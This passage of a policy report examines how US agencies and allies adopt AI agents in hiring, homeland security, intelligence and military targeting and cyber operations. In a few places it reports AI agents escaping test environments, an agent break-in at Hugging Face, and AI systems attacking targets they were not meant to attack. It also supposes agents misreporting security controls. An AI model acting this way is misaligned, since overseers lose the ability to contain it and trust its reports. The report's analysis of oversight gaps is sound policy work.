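Under M-25-21, a use of AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied this rule in August. AI that summarises applications is generally not a principal basis for the decision if the official independently reviews the underlying record and decides from that. If the official only ratifies the AI's output, the use is high-impact. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter because human involvement does not affect the classification.

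Suppose an agency has an orchestrator pick ten candidates from 400 applications. An official who spends five minutes on each file would need about 33 hours to read all of them, or 50 minutes to read only the chosen ten. If the official reads only the ten, the orchestrator has in effect rejected the other 390, which looks like a high-impact use under OPM's test. The agency therefore has to give up much of the time saved or carry out the seven practices, which gives it a motive to describe a quick glance as an independent review.

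OPM worries more that agencies are too careful. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that they had been "overly cautious" and had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Gabe Menchaca, a former OMB official, said in Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) that agencies often wait for OPM's permission even when they are already free to experiment. Some agencies could be avoiding harmless tools while others approve risky ones too easily.

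A rejected applicant who appeals also needs a record of what the agents did. Under guidance from the National Archives, agencies must keep AI material they rely on to make decisions, but not query results that nobody used. Each agency decides what counts as a record. If a subagent found evidence in the applicant's favour and the orchestrator left it out of its summary, an agency might treat that evidence as unused and delete it.

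### Homeland Security's waiver

A revised AI directive (139-08) took effect in September 2026 at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration. MeriTalk reports that DHS kept its bans on improper large-scale surveillance and on relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil enforcement penalties or denials of government benefits. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including these bans.

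| | Waiver under M-25-21 | Waiver under the DHS directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the chief AI officer can waive | One or more of the seven practices | Any requirement, including a ban |
| Justification | The practice would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations | Documented technical and operational reasons |
| Duration | The officer must recertify it every year | No expiry date, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology |
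| Who learns of it | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary | No notice to Congress or the public, according to the same group |

In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, FedScoop quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He also objects that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office has to review a waiver independently.

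The waiver can't override law, regulation or government-wide policy. If the chief AI officer waived the ban so that agents could refuse benefits on their own, the use would still be high-impact under M-25-21. DHS would need human oversight and a way to appeal, or a separate waiver that it would have to report to OMB. But M-25-21 doesn't itself ban relying solely on AI, and its seven practices don't apply to intelligence agencies. The DHS directive does cover the department's intelligence staff, so a waiver could remove more of the protection in intelligence work.

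Even without a waiver, the word "solely" makes the ban narrow. Suppose subagents check a claimant's income and identity, an orchestrator recommends refusal, and an official agrees after reading the orchestrator's summary for two minutes. DHS could argue that the official's judgement was a second basis for the decision. The use would still probably be high-impact, since the official never examined the record. The revised directive also treats translation as a support function that does not count as sole reliance on AI, although a mistranslated answer can decide an immigration case. M-25-21 is stricter, presuming translation to be high-impact when it directly informs a decision.

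The surveillance ban may soon matter in practice. In September ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible criminal behaviour in advance. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive.

### How DHS has applied the rules

DHS listed more than 200 AI uses in January 2026, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. More than 50 were high-impact in the updated list, which DHS published months after the April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes two changes that made the safeguards harder to check and one that revealed more about them:

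- ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the seven practices, and deleted the information about its safeguards. The tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- CBP decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and erased the risk information it had previously supplied.
- TSA upgraded a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but stated that an appeal process did not apply. Bowman thinks the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

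The rules did expose some of this, because critics could compare the two lists. But an agency's duties depend on how it classifies a tool, so it can reduce them by reclassifying the tool without changing it. DHS may have had good reasons that it didn't publish, and its record doesn't show how other departments behave.

As FedScoop describes them, none of these tools directs other agents. A document-review platform at CBP comes closest to working alone. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, it learns from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or irrelevant to a public request for records. The department's list includes the platform but omits its risk practices and whether DHS considers it high-impact.

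### Public-service agents in Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine has given an agent a small administrative job. In September 2025 it opened a public test of Diia.AI, an assistant on the state's digital services portal that could issue an income certificate when a user asked for one in a chat. The British government has moved more gradually, announcing in January 2026 that Anthropic would help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website, starting with help for people looking for work.

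Both governments began with services that people ask for, where mistakes are fairly easy to notice. A citizen can see that an income certificate has the wrong figure on it, and a jobseeker can ignore bad advice. The hardest American cases involve decisions against people who did not choose to deal with an agent. Success in Kyiv and London would therefore be little evidence that agents should refuse benefits. Advice can still do damage if it leads someone to miss a deadline. The Air Canada chatbot's false promise of a discount was a smaller example of harm from bad advice.

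### What intelligence officials have announced

In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the most detailed public forecast. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that AI "coworkers" will help analysts sort incoming material, draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

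Ellis promised that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But a key judgment is the main conclusion of an intelligence report, and an analyst who starts from a draft of it may find it harder to notice what the draft left out. His ten-year forecast for teams of agents is cautious about the technology, since Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents on one internal platform, but the CIA may need the time to prepare its data, security rules and staff.

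CIA director John Ratcliffe has since reorganised the agency's technology work. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, a new Directorate of Mission Systems will concentrate on cybersecurity and data, while offensive cyber operations have moved to a separate mission centre. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases of commercial technology within six months. It is also standardising its data and trying to make all of it easier to search. Agents can't do much with data they can't find or read, so the data work may affect their use more than the new structure does.

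The NSA planned to start its own reorganisation in October and finish by January 2027, with one mission centre for AI. ExecutiveBiz (2026) repeats this from a report based on an unnamed source. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, has mentioned using AI to sort large volumes of material so that analysts get to the important parts faster.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, has been the most explicit about agents. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, described a 90-day effort to build the agency's first AI platform for general use. DIA is adapting its ChatDIA tool to the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to other software. Kinney wants "agents and agents with agents", starting with older data and then moving to specific missions. ExecutiveGov reports that he called the way agents interact a matter of "tradecraft"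 that needs more work.

The FBI's AI Review Board assesses risks case by case and covers 139 uses, according to Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer. A board working this way can reject an obviously bad use, but it may miss problems that arise when two approved tools start exchanging information.

| Programme | Stage that officials have described | Agents directing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA report generated by AI | Done at least once | Not disclosed |
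| CIA "coworkers" | Announced for the coming years | Teams of agents expected within a decade |
| ChatDIA | An existing tool that DIA is adapting for agents | Planned |
| DIA's general AI platform | Under construction in 2026 | Planned |
| NSA's AI mission centre | Reorganisation planned for October 2026 to January 2027 | Not disclosed |
| FBI's 139 AI uses | The total doesn't separate pilots from tools in regular use | Not disclosed |

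Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, set out its general position on AI in *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021). The paper presents AI mainly as an aid to human analysts. It predates language-model agents, so it does not cover delegation between them. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic service MI5, publicly warned that future autonomous AI systems might evade human control. He was describing a threat that MI5 should prepare for, rather than setting a rule for its own AI agents.

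### Shared networks and closed compartments

About 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the main American network for top-secret material. Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, argued that agencies on it need clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, because one system's actions could affect every connected network. ExecutiveGov reports that he cited recent incidents in which AI companies' agents escaped from test environments.

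This network resembles Gradient Institute's middle tier, where organisations share rules but none controls every agent. Separate agreements between each pair of organisations would be impractical, since 600 organisations form 179,700 possible pairs. They would need common rules for identifying agents, recording their requests and stopping them. The Model Context Protocol can help control which database an agent can access, but it doesn't determine what information that agent may then share with another agency's agent.

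Intelligence agencies also divide secrets into *compartments*. Even someone with a top-secret clearance can see a compartment only if their work requires it and the agency has admitted them. Suppose an analyst who can see satellite images asks an orchestrator whether a factory makes missiles. The orchestrator sends one subagent to the images and another to a compartment the analyst can't see, which holds reports from a spy inside the factory. If the orchestrator answers "yes, confirmed", the analyst may guess that the agency has a human source there, even though the answer doesn't mention one.

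The obvious safeguard is to give the orchestrator and its subagents no more access than the analyst has. The system should also label each result with the restrictions on everything that contributed to it, so that later summaries keep them. But limiting access prevents agents from finding connections between compartments, which is one of the main reasons to use agents. An agency could instead send possible matches to a small group of people with access to both compartments. That group would need enough people to handle the matches, but adding people makes the secrets harder to protect.

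### Citizens' data and oversight after the fact

Under Executive Order 12333 of 1981, American intelligence agencies can collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Agents make such rules harder to apply because one request can lead to many searches. The 26-agent team from the first section carried out 260 actions. If one in 20 of these was a search for information about an American, the analyst's single question would lead to 13 searches that might each need a justification, and the analyst may not know about any of them.

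British law raises a similar difficulty. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency can select material from bulk collection for examination only for an approved purpose, and only if this is necessary and proportionate. A subagent can record a purpose for every search, but it is unclear whether software can judge proportionality on an official's behalf. A minister and an independent judicial commissioner approve the most intrusive warrants in advance, which is hard to reconcile with an orchestrator that decides what to search next partway through a job. Inspectors check later how the agencies used the warrants.

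In the United States, inspectors general, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and committees of Congress share oversight of the intelligence services. They mostly learn about mistakes afterward, often from the agency itself. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign surveillance database, each made by a person who was responsible for it.

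Suppose 100 analysts each give an orchestrator 20 instructions a day, and each instruction leads to 260 actions. That comes to 520,000 actions a day, or about 10.9 million in a month of 21 working days. If one action in 100,000 broke the rules, there would be about 109 violations that month, but an inspector's random sample of 1,000 actions would have only a 1% chance of containing any. Automated monitors could check every action, though they may miss the same problems the agents miss. An inspector would also need access to every compartment the agents had used.

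Civilian rules only partly cover intelligence work. M-25-21 encourages intelligence agencies to adopt its seven practices but doesn't require them to, and it exempts AI used in national security systems. A Department of Transportation (2026) policy refers readers to other rules for such systems, including the Director of National Intelligence's ethics principles. NSPM-11 also requires national security systems to be controllable. An exemption can cover only part of an organisation. The FBI's intelligence branches, for example, are exempt from the seven practices, but its ordinary police work is not, so an orchestrator that served both would have to apply different rules to different subagents.

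### How much secrecy hides

The public evidence shows what officials want more clearly than what their staff use. Ratcliffe spoke at an Amazon event, and companies that hope to sell to the agencies were an important audience for many of the other announcements. Officials have reasons to sound ambitious to these companies and to hide their best systems from foreign governments. The lack of public reports of agent teams at the CIA or NSA is therefore weak evidence that they have none.

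Secrecy is an even bigger problem for safety. OpenAI let outside investigators publish much of what happened in the break-in at Hugging Face, but a similar failure inside a classified network might never become public. Outsiders can't estimate how often such failures happen, or tell whether an agency that reports few incidents is careful or hasn't noticed them. Agencies could release some figures without revealing their methods, as the Director of National Intelligence has done with yearly counts of certain kinds of surveillance. The number of agents in use, the share that can start other agents and the number of actions blocked would be a useful start, if inspectors with full access checked the figures first.

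## How do the United States and its allies use agents in military planning, targeting and cyber operations?

The US armed forces have disclosed more about their AI agents than the intelligence services have. Military staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents, mostly for office work. Far fewer help defend the Army's networks, and the Pentagon is building a system in which agents give commanders options for strikes. The Army also wants agents that can attack enemy computers with little supervision.

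### The January strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), which also contained the "any lawful use" order described earlier. He named seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, and wanted a first demonstration of each by 9 July. The table adds the progress described in summer 2026 by *Agent Network*, an overview from Potomac Officers Club, a company that runs events for defence contractors. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

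| Project | Aim | Progress by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Troops sent four small drones at inflatable tanks in January; a second trial with 25 companies was due in June |
| Agent Network | Use agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | Announced in June |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war against enemies that use AI | Aim only |
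| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Aim only |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Aim only |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models | Over 1.2 million users by April |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to introduce office agents quickly and securely | Aim only |

Hegseth gave the armed services 30 days to choose at least three further projects, appoint someone to lead AI integration and hand over catalogues of their data. Any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

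He also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The barriers he listed include software approvals, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and limits on data sharing. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Some of these barriers are probably just paperwork, but the department finds out whether a model works by testing it. A long wait can leave staff using an old model with faults that the developer has already fixed in a newer one. But a newer model may be less likely to follow instructions than the one it replaces, which is why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

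The 30-day rule is also far from current practice. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney 2026) reports that the services usually take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. Courtney, a Navy officer, objects that the board deals with delays one at a time. When one service certifies a model, the others do not presume it is safe, so he proposes a standing system of shared certification. Adding a supplier can also take months. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would come to GenAI.mil soon, and it arrived on 31 August 2026.

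The board can't waive the defence act that Congress passed for fiscal year 2026. That act requires a policy on AI security, isolated test environments, and a team to set department-wide standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of models.

### Office work and AI-written code

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. It opened with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and ChatGPT. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three models may handle sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

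In March Google added Agent Designer to Gemini for Government. The tool lets staff create an agent by describing it in ordinary language. According to Executive Gov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*, typical jobs include listing the action items from a meeting and drafting a recommendation for an award. Staff built over 100,000 agents in five weeks. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which sells the tool, later put the total at more than half a million. The total is a poor guide to how many agents people still use.

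Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that a defence intelligence official described great enthusiasm for building agents but said governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Reviewing each of 500,000 agents for ten minutes would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 42 people, who would have to start again whenever the underlying model changed. The department probably doesn't need to inspect an agent that drafts award recommendations. It could limit what every agent on the platform can do and inspect only those that need more access.

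Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is also testing agents that do some of the paperwork for software approvals. This could shorten the three-to-six-month wait for approval. But if an agent reports a security control that doesn't exist and nobody checks, the department could approve unsafe software faster.

The department's rules for AI-written code took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk reports that the department treats such code as "unverified input" and requires the same or similar review and security tests as for code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models and versions they used. They can't enter non-public military information into an AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems.

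These rules suit programs that developers write, review and then install. They fit less well when a subagent writes a short script in the middle of a job and runs it immediately. The rules cover scripts, but they require review before code enters a codebase, and a throwaway script may never enter one.

### Defending the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, set up Task Force Lexington in April to train agents for particular jobs. The task force began with a few jobs, such as data engineer, and by October had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams find intruders in military networks and remove them.

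Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the task force introduces agents gradually, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The task force trains an agent for one job and has it practise in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect real systems. The agent then moves to the Army's part of the department's network, where human operators check its work and retrain it if necessary. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* adds that the agents are trained to standards similar to those for personnel.

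Eubank wants to loosen the limits as agents improve. In August he said that people were responsible for all risk and that no agent could accept risk on its own behalf. On 12 October he said that all work still had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk (2026).

Eubank also reported that, so far, none of the agents had strayed. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the command was assessing its own programme and gave the agents too little freedom to show how they would behave with fewer checks. He didn't say how low an agent's error rate would have to be for it to work alone. The daily checks also take up staff time, so the command has the same reason as companies to loosen them.

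Work on agents is moving faster than the U.S. Army once planned. The Army's *Forging the Future* describes an earlier roadmap that projected semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

Project Griffin would let agents act against intruders as well as find them. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, expected to announce contracts on 16 October with two companies chosen from over 100 submissions. The agents would respond within limits set by a human operator, or together with one. In August, Pugh said they might one day respond autonomously.

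Letting an agent act on alerts is riskier than having it only raise them. The Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to Pugh's remarks in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Suppose a system with that detection rate examines a million events, of which 100 are malicious, and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000. It would catch 90 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A human analyst can dismiss the false alarms, but an agent that blocked every flagged computer would disrupt about 11 harmless users for each attacker it stopped. This false-alarm rate is assumed, and the Army would need to know the real one before letting agents respond alone.

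The argument for automatic defence is that an attacker's agents may move too fast for a person to respond. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes an April exercise in which officials and executives from 14 companies examined how agents could help resist continuous attacks during an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Defenders can't choose when such attacks come, so limited responses that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes, seem a sensible place to begin. Eubank himself leaves open whether people are ready to let an agent act.

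### Planning, Maven and Agent Network

Agents could also help write war plans. Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military, is developing agents for this under a project called Thunderforge. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026), who both work for Scale AI, write that the agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test possible courses of action. They contrast this with plans that take two years to write and are often out of date when finished. The simulations could reveal a weak supply line that planners had missed. But if every simulation is based on the wrong assumption that an enemy will retreat, running more of them only makes the staff more confident in a bad plan.

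The US military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. An article reposted by SoylentNews reports that it draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. The system marks possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones, and proposes a weapon for each target. The head of the agency that oversaw Maven said it could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person unit from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

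The war with Iran greatly increased Maven's use. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

In March, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the military, with a human still in the loop, was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, which implies more than 500 strikes a day. The pace may have varied, or the two men may have counted differently. Both described speed, but neither said what share of strikes hit the wrong people or buildings.

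Maven predates the current generation of agents. Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on 25 June, would use them to search continuously for important developments. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders clearly presented options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

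Agent Network builds on the Palantir software that underpins Maven, so it appears to extend Maven rather than replace it. Lumbra, a newer company, supplies software for coordinating the agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that Agent Network will first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Units will share a network of agents instead of building their own.

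The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. By that description, it is a decision-support system. But "predictive targeting" could mean forecasting either where a known missile launcher will go next or which vehicles or people will become targets. The second use would give the agents much more influence over whom the military attacks, even if a commander approves every strike.

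Some critics doubt that agents are good enough for this work. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it reads or writes, so it can't reliably solve tasks that need more. The argument is weaker for an agent than for a single answer, because an agent can write more text or use an ordinary program for the calculation. But extra computation doesn't help if the agent starts with wrong information, such as a mislabelled photograph.

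The department promises "rigorous testing" of Agent Network. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported in March that Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed a centre for protecting civilians. With half the staff, the office will find it harder to test a new model every few weeks.

### From a satellite image to a decision

Suppose a satellite photographs two vehicles that look like missile launchers leaving an enemy base. The table shows how the image might lead to a strike. It combines the functions officials have described for Maven and Agent Network with ordinary military procedure, and the actual sequence may differ.

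| Step | What the software does | Where a person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Receives the image | Intelligence staff decided earlier what the satellite should watch |
| Detection | Labels the vehicles as possible launchers | An analyst can check the label, if the procedure includes this |
| Matching | Agents compare the image with intercepted signals, past reports and the positions of friendly forces | Staff decided earlier which data the agents may search |
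| Options | Agents or other software propose watching the vehicles or striking them | Staff can remove an option, add one or question the evidence |
| Decision | Displays the options and supporting evidence | The commander chooses, asks for more information or does nothing; a lawyer may advise |
| Strike | Passes on the order | The crew can stop if they see a problem and there is still time |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after | The commander decides whether to strike again |

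The department's promise mainly concerns the commander's decision, while an analyst may or may not check the label on the image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency then overseeing Maven, said that by June the system would begin sending commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in the process.

If the vehicles are really fuel trucks and nobody corrects the label, the strike will be a mistake even if every later step works properly. The matching agents might find signals that seem to confirm the error, because fuel trucks and launchers often use the same roads and bases. A commander reading the summary needs a quick way to open the original image and see whether a person has checked it.

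Agents can also limit commanders' choices by screening out options before commanders see them, as hiring software does with job applicants. If agents reduce 1,000 observations to five proposals, staff could review a random sample of the observations the agents set aside, though they may not have time during a war.

### NATO and Britain

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Britain's Strategic Defence Review promised in June 2025 to build a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The British Army has tested an early form of this, called Asgard, in an exercise in Estonia. Both programmes use AI to speed up targeting. Orchestrated agents could later run on such systems, but the programmes' public descriptions don't establish that one agent already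 directs others.

Sharing agents would create problems that a single country's system doesn't have. Allies follow different rules about which targets they may attack and which secrets they share with whom. Suppose a British agent sends an American orchestrator the location of a building, with a warning that British rules forbid striking it. If a subagent drops the warning from its summary, the American commander may not know that Britain objects. A required field for each country's restrictions would help. NATO would also have to decide who can stop an agent working for several countries at once.

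### Agents that attack

Army Cyber Command's plans for using agents in attack go much further than its current use of them in defence. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents written for potential contractors to describe a programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. The command is working on it with an Army technology centre and a defence nonprofit, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center. They want agents that can navigate an adversary's computer systems, identify targets and "neutralize" them. Neutralizing a target can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, 2026).

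The main safeguard described is a set of triggers that operators configure in advance to determine what the agents attack and where. The tool also "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the nonprofit's page, and the Army wants the agents to report back as little as possible. Operators would then have few chances to notice a mistake or call off an attack. The command did not answer Biddle's questions, including how it would prevent unintended damage.

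ECHOTRIBBLE is still at an early stage, and there is no public evidence of a working tool. The Army assessed 65 proposals, heard presentations from five companies in early October, and on 8 October picked one candidate for a possible contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls the idea "incredibly dangerous". He points out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked targets they were not supposed to attack. The incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI support his point, although those agents ran without the usual cyber filters. The Army would have to remove such filters too, because a model that refuses to attack computers could not do this job.

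Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worries that an agent could disrupt the systems it passes through to reach its target. For example, an adversary may be operating through the computers of an American water utility, and an agent could shut down the utility on its way to the adversary. A trigger that correctly identifies the target doesn't prevent this unless it also limits the agent's route.

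William Marcellino of RAND compares agents with young Marines, whom commanders trust with loaded weapons because the Marines know enough about the world to recognise an action they shouldn't take. He says in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* that current public AI lacks this knowledge. But the Hugging Face break-in showed that such knowledge may not be enough.

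The Army has argued for agents in general but has not publicly defended ECHOTRIBBLE. A week before Biddle's report, Pugh argued that adversaries will use AI whatever rules the United States adopts, so fear shouldn't stop the Army from giving its own operators the same advantage. This argument is persuasive for defence, where a slow response can mean losing the network, but less so for attack, because the attacker can often choose when to act and has time to ask for approval.

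A better argument for autonomy in attack is that the Army wants the tool to work in networks cut off from the internet, where operators may be unable to send instructions. They would then have to rely on an agent that acts alone or give up the operation. Human hackers also make mistakes, and an agent with narrow limits might cause less damage than a hurried person. But those limits have to work without outside help. The agent should stop when it is uncertain or its time runs out, and software should enforce the list of systems it can access. The Army could test the agent on copies of civilian networks and measure how often it exceeds its limits before using it on a real one.

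Eubank's promise that a human checks all work applies to the present, so it doesn't contradict the plan. Still, if his command follows its own gradual method, ECHOTRIBBLE should need far more evidence than an agent that searches the Army's own network for intruders.

### The order of adoption

The use of agents is so far most advanced in office work, followed by network defence and then by planning and targeting, where officials promise that people will make the decisions. Offensive agents are still at the proposal stage. As in the earlier insurance example, agents are used first for work where mistakes are easy to correct. An employee can rewrite a bad memo, and the Army can usually reconnect a computer it has wrongly blocked, but nobody can undo a strike.

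This order is based on how much agents may do, and the announcements did not follow it exactly. Agent Network was public months before Eubank described his complete team of defensive agents. The order also does not hold for AI in general, since Maven was helping to choose targets years before staff could build their own office agents. A war can also speed up one kind of use independently of the others, as it did when the number of Maven users doubled.

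Drones may be the next place where agents and weapons meet. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Whether a particular drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on a separate policy, Directive 3000.09. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

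| Date | What the Pentagon plans to do |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers, including its power to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

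A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't grant it, the memo provides for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has, so parts of the organisation could start work without a vote.

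## When does software that directs weapons count as an autonomous weapon?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) determines which American weapons need special approval because of their autonomy. The same rules may apply to software that chooses targets for hundreds of drones at once, although most discussion of the directive concerns missiles and drones themselves. The 2023 text is the current public version and replaced one from 2012.

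### What the directive says about human judgment

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the targets.

| Category | Who selects the targets | What an operator does after activation | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Nothing, if the weapon attacks only what an operator selected | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches and can stop an attack | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
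| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Nothing | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is too general.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. They can exercise this judgment in advance, for example by choosing a weapon, an area and a two-hour period and then leaving the weapon to find its own targets. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, said that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

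The directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop incoming missiles, while staff planning a strike on a bridge may have days. This is a reasonable argument against a single fixed rule, but the flexibility makes it hard to show that a commander exercised too little judgment.

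Other requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must show operators its status and give them a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

### Who must approve an autonomous weapon?

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before the armed forces can use it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results and the weapon's legality. An approved weapon needs a new review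 if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval. A new model inside an orchestrator could trigger that review, as under the rules for civilian agencies.

Several kinds of defensive weapon are exempt from senior review. A supervised system, for example, can defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles, as long as it targets objects and not people. The 2023 text added an exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. He also pointed out that a tank counts as an object even though it usually has people inside.

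The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so the Army could develop ECHOTRIBBLE, its planned system of agents for attacking enemy computers, without this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon when there is an urgent military need, and the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When campaigners asked again in early 2023, the department declined to discuss specific weapons. It has remained largely silent about the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

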